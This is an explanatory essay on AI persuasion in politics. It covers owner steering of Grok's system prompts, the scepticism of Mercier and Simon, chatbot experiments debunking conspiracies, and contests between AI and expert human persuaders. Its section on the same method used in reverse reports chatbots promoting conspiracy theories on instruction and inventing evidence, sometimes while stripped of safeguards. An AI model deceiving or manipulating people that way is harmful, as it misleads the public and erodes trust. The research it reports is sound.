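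Few people see a typical Grok reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, a period that includes the episode. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. But 18 per cent of the requests in the sample asked Grok to check whether something was true, and *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. An owner who changes Grok's instructions therefore reaches a large public, even though most replies have small audiences. View counts do not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, but researchers have since tested this with a chatbot that its owner could covertly steer.

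### How precisely an owner can steer

Musk has also intervened openly. WUSF (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, an issue he campaigns on.

*The New York Times* tested whether changes like this formed a pattern. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using different system prompts that xAI had written over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* reports that a version sold to businesses, which did not use these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. This is strong evidence that the prompts caused the slant. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third had moved to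 the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

A system prompt is easy to change, but its effects are hard to control. After xAI instructed Grok in early July to be "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and withdrew the instruction for a few days.

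Outsiders have trouble following these changes. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which was more than some competitors did. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such disclosure by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their leading systems. But Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July had never appeared in the prompts it published. A company that publishes its instructions by hand can leave some out, deliberately or by accident. Apart from any legal limits, users have only the company's word that the list is complete.

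Owners may also not use the advantages that AI gives them. Elon Musk's company xAI uses its language model to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that it presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using software that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. By this measure, the Grokipedia article was more conservative than the Wikipedia article for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. If Musk were using the encyclopedia to help his own candidates, the shift should have been largest for Republicans in races where his political fund, America PAC, had spent money. The shift was 0.172 for those Republicans and 0.156 for Republicans in comparable races, a difference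 that chance could easily explain.

Koch and Posztos found that ideology explained the pattern better than party did. Grokipedia made conservative politicians sound more conservative and liberal ones more liberal, perhaps because the model writes about politicians as their supporters would. Their software cannot fully distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so some of the difference may come from the views described. The comparison also covers only 27 Republicans whose races the fund had entered, which is enough to rule out strong favouritism but not slight favouritism.

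### Cheap persuasion for people without money

The opposing argument is that AI spreads persuasive skill more widely. A large campaign can already hire consultants, speechwriters and canvassers, while a tenants' group usually cannot, so a cheap and capable chatbot helps the tenants more. *AI out-persuades expert humans* allows that small charities and grassroots activists could compete better with established rivals. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies the same argument to elections. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle, and the article expects inexpensive chatbots to reduce the disadvantage of campaigns that cannot spend on that scale.

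Owning the largest model was not a decisive advantage in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also raised the effect of a freely available model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one of those versions of GPT-4o.

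However, the small model relied on a second model to pick the best of its draft replies, and that second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people. A government or a well-funded campaign could collect data like that, but a tenants' group would need somebody to give it the finished system.

Equal skill also does not give both sides an equal audience. At the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, a charity with $1,000 could hold about 270 conversations, and a party with $1 million could hold about 270,000 if it could find that many willing people. Cheap AI narrows the gap in the quality of arguments but not the gap in advertising budgets. It probably helps small groups most where they already have people's attention, such as on their own mailing lists or at public meetings.

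A group that rents a chatbot also depends on the supplier to let the chatbot argue the group's case. Models that anyone can download avoid this dependence, but governments and fraudsters can download them too. Clark describes the decision about who gets access as a political choice. Leaving it to the market would make advertising and marketing far more effective, while reserving persuasive AI for governments would give authoritarian rulers a tool for staying in power. Restricting access to governments may already be impractical, because nobody can recall a model that people have copied to their own computers.

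## The view that mass persuasion will stay difficult

Harari's argument and the worry about who controls AI both depend on the premise that a good enough AI could change what large numbers of people think. Many researchers in political science and communication doubt this, because campaigns have spent enormous sums trying to change minds and have usually changed few. These sceptics mostly accept that chatbots argue well, but they doubt that a shortage of good arguments was the main obstacle to mass persuasion.

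### Attention is scarce

A message cannot persuade anyone who does not notice it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) point out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that machines can multiply the amount of text but not the amount people can read. Writing a political message was already cheap before AI, and the expensive part was getting people to look at it.

Many people pay very little attention to politics. SmarterArticles' *The Comfortable Exit* (2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries and territories in which 25 per cent of respondents followed the news at most once a week and had little or no interest in it, up from 16 per cent in 2021. In Zaller's model, these people are the easiest to persuade when a message reaches them, but messages seldom do. Few people seem to want a political chatbot either. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the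 journal *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

This is a good argument about campaigns that have to find an audience, but it is much weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult, because those people are already paying attention. For example, one user asked Grok about HBO's name and was reading the reply when it turned to South Africa.

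### People are wary of unknown sources

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave an evolutionary argument for this. Animals keep communicating only if listeners benefit on average, since listeners who were regularly misled would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans can rely on what others say because they check both the claim and the speaker, which Mercier calls "open vigilance".

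He thinks people are most sceptical when they cannot tell where a message comes from and cannot argue with its sender, which is true of most political messages. Their usual mistake is then to reject something true. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite a pooled analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news.

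One objection is that vigilance evolved in small groups and may fail against professional marketing, as human appetites fail against snack food. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only around 10 per cent. But a small daily error in one direction adds up over the years, and so might a slight slant in a chatbot that someone uses every day. A reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

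Mercier's theory also suggests why a chatbot might persuade better than a leaflet. People can argue with a chatbot, and he says that good arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. But people may not use the chance to argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed low-stakes matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind.

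### Rival campaigns offset one another

In a contested election, voters hear from more than one side. If one party's chatbot wins over 2 per cent of voters and the other party's wins back as many, neither party gains. Improving both chatbots equally would not change the result.

Rival messages can also weaken each other's effect on a single voter. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) cites research showing that framing, which means stressing one aspect of an issue over others, has less effect and often none when people hear both sides. Once voters have every consideration in mind, many go by the party label.

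If campaigns are powerful but cancel out, a party with a far better chatbot than its opponent could win a great many votes, but it would gain much less if competition makes each voter hard to move. Randomised experiments can distinguish between these explanations, because an opponent does not know which voters are in the treated group and so cannot target a response at them alone. Kalla and Broockman found no average effect in such experiments, and concluded that campaigns' efforts to persuade voters directly were having no effect rather than cancelling out.

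Neither version covers an owner who slants a chatbot's answers, since no rival takes part in that conversation.

### More supply does not create more demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that producing more misinformation increases consumption only if people want more than they can already find. False stories are plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most of the audience is a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. These users want material that supports a broad narrative, which many existing stories already do. Likewise, conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

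AI can also make accurate news more appealing. Because people read so much more of it, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much to tip the balance. Suppose that 1 in every 100 items someone reads is misleading. If misleading items became 50 per cent more appealing, this person would read half an item more. The other 99 would need to become only about 0.5 per cent more appealing to gain as much:

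99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.5 items

Counting items doesn't measure their consequences, so it would miss the effect of a single false story that mattered a great deal. The argument also covers only material that people choose to read. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a political aside did not seek out the aside. Simon, Altay and Mercier exclude chatbots' accidental errors and acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

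### What advertisements and canvassers achieved

The sceptics' case draws on experiments that mostly predate chatbots able to hold a political conversation. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 such experiments, run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The researchers showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, then asked them about the candidates. The 49 campaign advertisements shifted opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on voting intention, 0.7 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from chance.

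Lack of attention cannot explain these small effects, because more than nine in ten of the people shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one. The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones.

The study also shows how selective publication could mislead readers. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four large effects, three of them from advertisements that backfired. The fourth was a gain of 0.43 points, according to the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*.

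Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments in real campaigns with nine of their own, run with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Their best estimate was that letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations have no effect on whom people vote for in a general election. They gave the same estimate for television and online advertising, based on less evidence. Contact many months before an election changed some minds, but the effect faded before election day. Contact close to the election usually had no effect even at first.

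Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. Careful targeting also sometimes worked. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. In one state, targeting based on these experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and experience.

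Repeated advertising did not change much either. Simon and Altay describe an eight-month online campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each and produced only small changes in turnout. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

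### What Felix Simon has conceded

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, has revised the sceptical case as the evidence has changed. In 2023, he, Altay and Mercier considered it unproven that AI could write more persuasive personalised content. They called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation. In July 2025, after a year in which nearly half the world's population could vote, he and Altay concluded that the predicted disruption had not happened, and that politicians' readiness to lie and break norms had mattered much more than AI.

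Later in 2025, Simon accepted in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that chatbots change opinions, mainly by giving people a lot of information. But he thought they were nowhere near swinging elections. He expected people to discount chatbots they disliked, as they already discount politicians and newspapers.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can now beat seasoned campaigners at raising money, at least in experiments, though he writes that he would have been sceptical of this five years ago. He now treats persuasiveness as the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder.

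He also accepts that persuasion has become very cheap in theory, citing Chen and colleagues' estimates of the cost per persuaded voter. He concedes more than he needs to, because those estimates rest on assumptions that favour chatbots over advertisements.

The 2023 paper underestimated how persuasive AI would become, but its scepticism about personal targeting has held up well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual made them little more persuasive. These experiments also did not test the paper's claim about demand, because their audiences were recruited and the results could not show whether people would seek out more misinformation.

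### Why Simon worries more about trust

In his 2025 essay, Simon argues that AI could harm democracy without persuading anyone to change their vote. Governments, parties and news organisations are adopting AI when many people already distrust them. Much of the public dislikes these uses and expects AI to make the institutions worse. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if such meddling is rare or has no effect.

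This may seem inconsistent with Mercier's view that opinions are hard to move. If a chatbot cannot change a voter's mind about a candidate, why would AI change her mind about the government? One answer is that trust depends partly on experience. A woman who writes to her council about a missed benefit payment and gets a confident, wrong answer from a chatbot has reason to trust the council less, even though nobody tried to persuade her. In Mercier's account, people also already tend to err on the side of distrust.

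However, Simon's evidence is mostly about what people expect, and people can expect AI to damage institutions without losing trust because of it. He also considers elected leaders who ignore the law and the courts a far more serious threat to democracy than persuasive AI.

### What the old averages leave open

The average effect of advertising may be a poor guide to what chatbots can do, because an advertisement gives every viewer the same message, whereas a chatbot can ask a voter why she is hesitating and respond to her reason. But canvassers also hold conversations, and Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments, which tested canvassing, evidently show that conversation alone is not enough to persuade voters.

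To make mass persuasion easier, chatbots would have to be more persuasive than human campaigners. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots changed more minds than professional canvassers, but the participants had agreed to take part and were not being canvassed at home just before a general election. Party loyalty also seems to limit chatbots. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on earlier trials, notes that chatbots promoting a national candidate persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate. They had the least effect in the United States, where politics is highly polarised.

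Coppock said in Yale University's summary, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that effects as small as those his team found could still decide a close election. Among a million voters, a lasting shift of 0.7 percentage points would add 7,000 votes, and would change the margin by 14,000 if all of them came from the main opponent. But it would be difficult to reach every voter and make the effect last. Referendums and primaries are more exposed to persuasion than general elections because they lack the party labels that seem to protect voters from it.

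*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible, and it finds no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt very large effects but a much weaker reason to doubt small ones, since nobody could tell from an election result that chatbots had moved it by half a point.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI is yet more persuasive than professionals outside experiments, but says this is surprisingly hard to know. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, inventing ideologies and changing what people believe everyone else knows. Trials of advertisements and doorstep visits tested none of these.

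## The view that persuasive machines can improve public belief

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks AI persuasion may be good news. He agrees with sceptics, who mostly think the danger has been exaggerated, that chatbots have modest effects which may not last, but he is encouraged by how they achieve them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed language models to use different techniques, such as appealing to social norms or to the listener's moral values, and the most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence.

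Stafford concludes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a citizen's mind. Chatbots persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, but the persuader in a conversation no longer has to be human. He expects people whose case fits the facts to keep an advantage, because journalists, fact-checkers, friends and events will keep contradicting those whose case does not.

But if chatbots' effects are as small and brief as Stafford suspects, they cannot do much good either. The best evidence for a larger benefit comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Ordinary corrections usually weaken belief in these theories only a little, and often not at all among committed believers.

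### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often argued that people believe conspiracy theories because doing so meets a need, such as the desire to feel in control. If they are right, facts should do little to change these beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers have rarely seen good counterevidence. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may hold the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons.

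Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who rated it at least 50. The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue against the theory. The two exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

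In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. About 27 per cent of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2 per cent of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The drop in belief showed no significant change after ten days or two months. The political opinions measured in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had mostly moved back by the follow-up, but that came later, after at least five months.

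The method also worked on politically charged theories, and belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election fell by 10.6 points. The method worked less well on people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, lowering their belief by 5.8 points.

Expressed in standard deviations, the two main effects are 1.15 and 0.79, which is very large for this kind of research. Part of the reason is that the study included only believers, whose ratings were close together to begin with. The first figure implies a standard deviation of

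16.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 14.6 points

With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same change in belief would count as 0.67.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not reduce belief in these, though there were too few cases for a reliable estimate.

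In June 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the paper, issued a formal warning about its data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, but *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice. The exact figures are therefore provisional, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

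### Whether the facts do the work

People might change their minds because a chatbot is patient, polite and seemingly neutral, rather than because of the facts it presents. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others they were entering a debate. They also halved the length of the replies, told the model to inform rather than persuade, and replaced the conversation with a single message. The chatbot still reduced belief substantially in each case. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or argument.

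The result with the warning suggests that the chatbot did not manipulate participants by hiding its purpose, since revealing that purpose should then have weakened its effect. The single message worked without a back-and-forth, which complicates Stafford's claim that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting. But the message answered reasons that the participant had just typed out, which a leaflet or a television programme cannot do.

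People might also defer to a machine because they think it is impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All were talking to GPT-4o. In the group that expected an expert, 45 per cent later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about the same amount whichever label people saw. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots weaken belief in conspiracy theories about health despite being recognisable as AI. The two studies differ on whether the AI label makes chatbots less persuasive, but neither suggests that it explains their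 success.

Conversations with AI also seem to weaken belief in conspiracy theories to which people are emotionally attached. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that short conversations reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which prejudice and religious or ethnic identity may help to sustain.

### Expert knowledge without the experts

If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, a person with the same facts should persuade about as well. But in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues point out that even a well-informed human knows only a small part of the evidence relevant to all the theories people might raise. A structural engineer can explain why the World Trade Center collapsed, but may know little about vaccine trials. A chatbot can discuss both, at any hour, with someone who would never read a technical report on either.

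Some people hope that chatbots will bring expert opinion to the public. Boissin and colleagues tested this most directly in the half of their experiment that did not concern conspiracies. Participants in that half held some other belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. A two-round conversation moved them modestly towards expert opinion, reducing their confidence in the belief by about 5 points, half the reduction for conspiracy theories.

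It is less clear that this restores experts' authority. Someone with authority can expect people to accept a claim because of who is making it. In these experiments, people changed their minds after seeing the evidence, and believing that it came from an expert made no measurable difference. More people may therefore accept epidemiologists' findings without trusting epidemiologists any more than before. The chatbot still depends on their research for much of the evidence it cites.

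The people who are hardest for experts to reach may also be harder for chatbots to reach. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, belief fell more among people with more trust in institutions and in AI, although it also fell among those with very little trust in AI.

Political leaders could weaken that trust further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot correcting people's misconceptions persuades them less when they think it is politically biased. The stronger of the study's two treatments also reduced willingness to use AI for such a conversation again by 0.20 standard deviations and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's corrections therefore has a reason to call it biased, whether or not it is.

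Chatbots also have to get people's attention. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested in 2024 that search engines could answer queries about conspiracy theories with tailored summaries, and that AI accounts could reply to misleading posts. But they doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot, which they had paid their own participants to do.

### The same method in reverse

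Stafford's optimism depends on false theories being harder to defend because there is less good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

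The researchers tested the standard GPT-4o, with and without an instruction to use only accurate claims, and a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. In a later experiment, they gave more advanced models from four companies explicit permission to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of checkable claims that were false when the model was instructed to promote the theory.

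| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Models that fabricated more were not reliably more persuasive. The proportion of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude moved people further.

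Participants had little sense of being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI also rose more among those who talked to the promoting chatbot. Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to anything that looks like a fact, because they cannot check claims during a conversation.

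The effects were not fully symmetric, as arguments against the theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with only 7 per cent for arguments supporting it. The participants were undecided, with an average starting belief of 55, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could convert someone who firmly rejects a theory.

Chatbots also had more effect on what people were willing to say in public when they argued against a false theory than when they argued for it. In the experiment with the four companies' models, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically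 significant. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake. Participants could not publish their posts, so this is evidence only about intentions.

### Who instructs the model, and with what facts

The same model can therefore correct a false belief or create one, depending on its instructions. A health ministry could use it to answer parents' worries about a vaccine, and a seller of fake cures could use it to increase them.

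The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not, and often argued against it instead. But an operator who wants to mislead people will not add such an instruction, so a safeguard against dishonest operators has to come from the developer. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, for example, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly complied, so developers do not routinely build in this resistance.

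A model required to make only true statements can still lead people to a false conclusion. Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief slightly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Among the conversations in which the standard model promoted a belief, the most accurate quarter still raised that belief by 11.5 points, close to the average for all of them.

A model's accuracy also depends on honest sources. Stafford describes a pessimistic scenario in which political camps compete for useful facts, invent those they cannot find, and finally take over the institutions that produce facts, so that the "right" ones reach the models. A chatbot that cites a falsified crime statistic would mislead people while following its instructions to be accurate. Stafford replies that politics already works partly like this, and that partial corruption does not amount to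 complete corruption.

He also expects that people will trust chatbots less if they start pushing falsehoods, which would naturally limit their influence. He points out that people have always been able to fill books with lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues provide some support, because they found that corrections worked. In their first experiment, participants were told in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers who had arranged the deception also corrected it immediately. Someone misled by a real campaign would first have to come across the correction, and might by then trust the misleading chatbot more.

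Distrust would also be hard to limit to the chatbots that deserve it. A man who discovers that one chatbot lied to him about a vaccine may be less willing to listen to another, even if it has the evidence that would change his mind.

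## Do language models persuade better than expert humans, and why?

Researchers can compare a chatbot with a human persuader by giving both the same topic and similar listeners, then measuring whose listeners change their minds more. Until recently, these comparisons usually found the two about equally persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which political messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those written by professional consultants. Tadepalli cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and humans equally persuasive on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Some newer studies found chatbots as persuasive as people or more so, but those people were online workers with no special skill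 at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a much harder test. Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked with seven colleagues to run four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

In three of the experiments, participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A website randomly paired each of them with an AI or a human persuader to discuss one of ten positions on British policy. The two exchanged typed messages for up to ten rounds, which usually took about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

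The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The human persuaders came from three groups. The researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters voted on which positions they could argue best, and everyone else then had to argue those positions too. The best performer in each human group could win £1,000.

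| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, and the debaters moved it by about two-thirds as much. Skill made a difference among the humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary online workers.

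A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. No one's estimate exceeded the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest, for a debater, was 9.9. These estimates are rough, because most people held only eight to 25 conversations, and the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance alone could have produced about 16. People who persuade strangers by text as well as these models must be rare, though the experiments cannot rule them out.

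The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who started out against the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI's lead was smallest among people who already leaned towards the position and had less room to move.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and the researchers tried the same approach with 43 of the debaters. The debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

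The debaters then faced new listeners on the same issues. Their messages were 19 per cent longer than before, and they made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 comes from an analysis that combines all three experiments on opinions.)

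The human debaters were at a disadvantage because they wrote less than the AI and took longer. They averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote replies about as long as the debaters' replies.

The delay was easy to impose but the length was not, because language models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day according to how far the model had strayed:

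new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose they wanted 51 words, and after 40 per cent of the conversations the model had averaged 60. The next day's target would be

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

If the model then averaged 45 words for the rest of the experiment, its overall average would come to 51.

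Slowing the AI cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. This is the study's most informative result, because the fast and slow versions had the same instructions to rely on evidence and talked to randomly assigned listeners in the same experiment. If the models had been winning by understanding people better or choosing better words, they should have kept some of their lead at 55 words a reply.

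The test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The website also slowed the humans down by blocking pasting, to stop them using AI-written text, and by not letting them type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters.

### Winning by volume

The researchers attribute the AI's persuasiveness to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. The fast AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. On 100-point scales, listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human than the fast one.

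Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did. Adjusting for the number of claims left no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

But the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a rise of 54 per cent, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12, over an average of 6.4 rounds to the debaters' 4.7, and was no more persuasive. Per claim, the coached debaters were therefore more persuasive than the slowed AI, perhaps because they chose their points well or adapted them better to the listener. The full-speed AI was more persuasive overall because it made about eight times as many claims as the debaters.

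Nobody yet knows why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little. Someone who hears 37 claims is also more likely to hear one that matters to her, such as the effect of a rent cap on her own street. Or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. This last explanation fits least well with Stafford's view that chatbots persuade by informing people, because a list could impress a listener without teaching her anything.

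At the follow-up five to ten months later, most of both effects had gone, but the AI had kept 14 per cent of its original effect and the humans 5 per cent. This suggests an answer to a related worry, that the AI persuaded listeners because they could not argue back against 294 words arriving at once. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

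### What makes one model more persuasive than another

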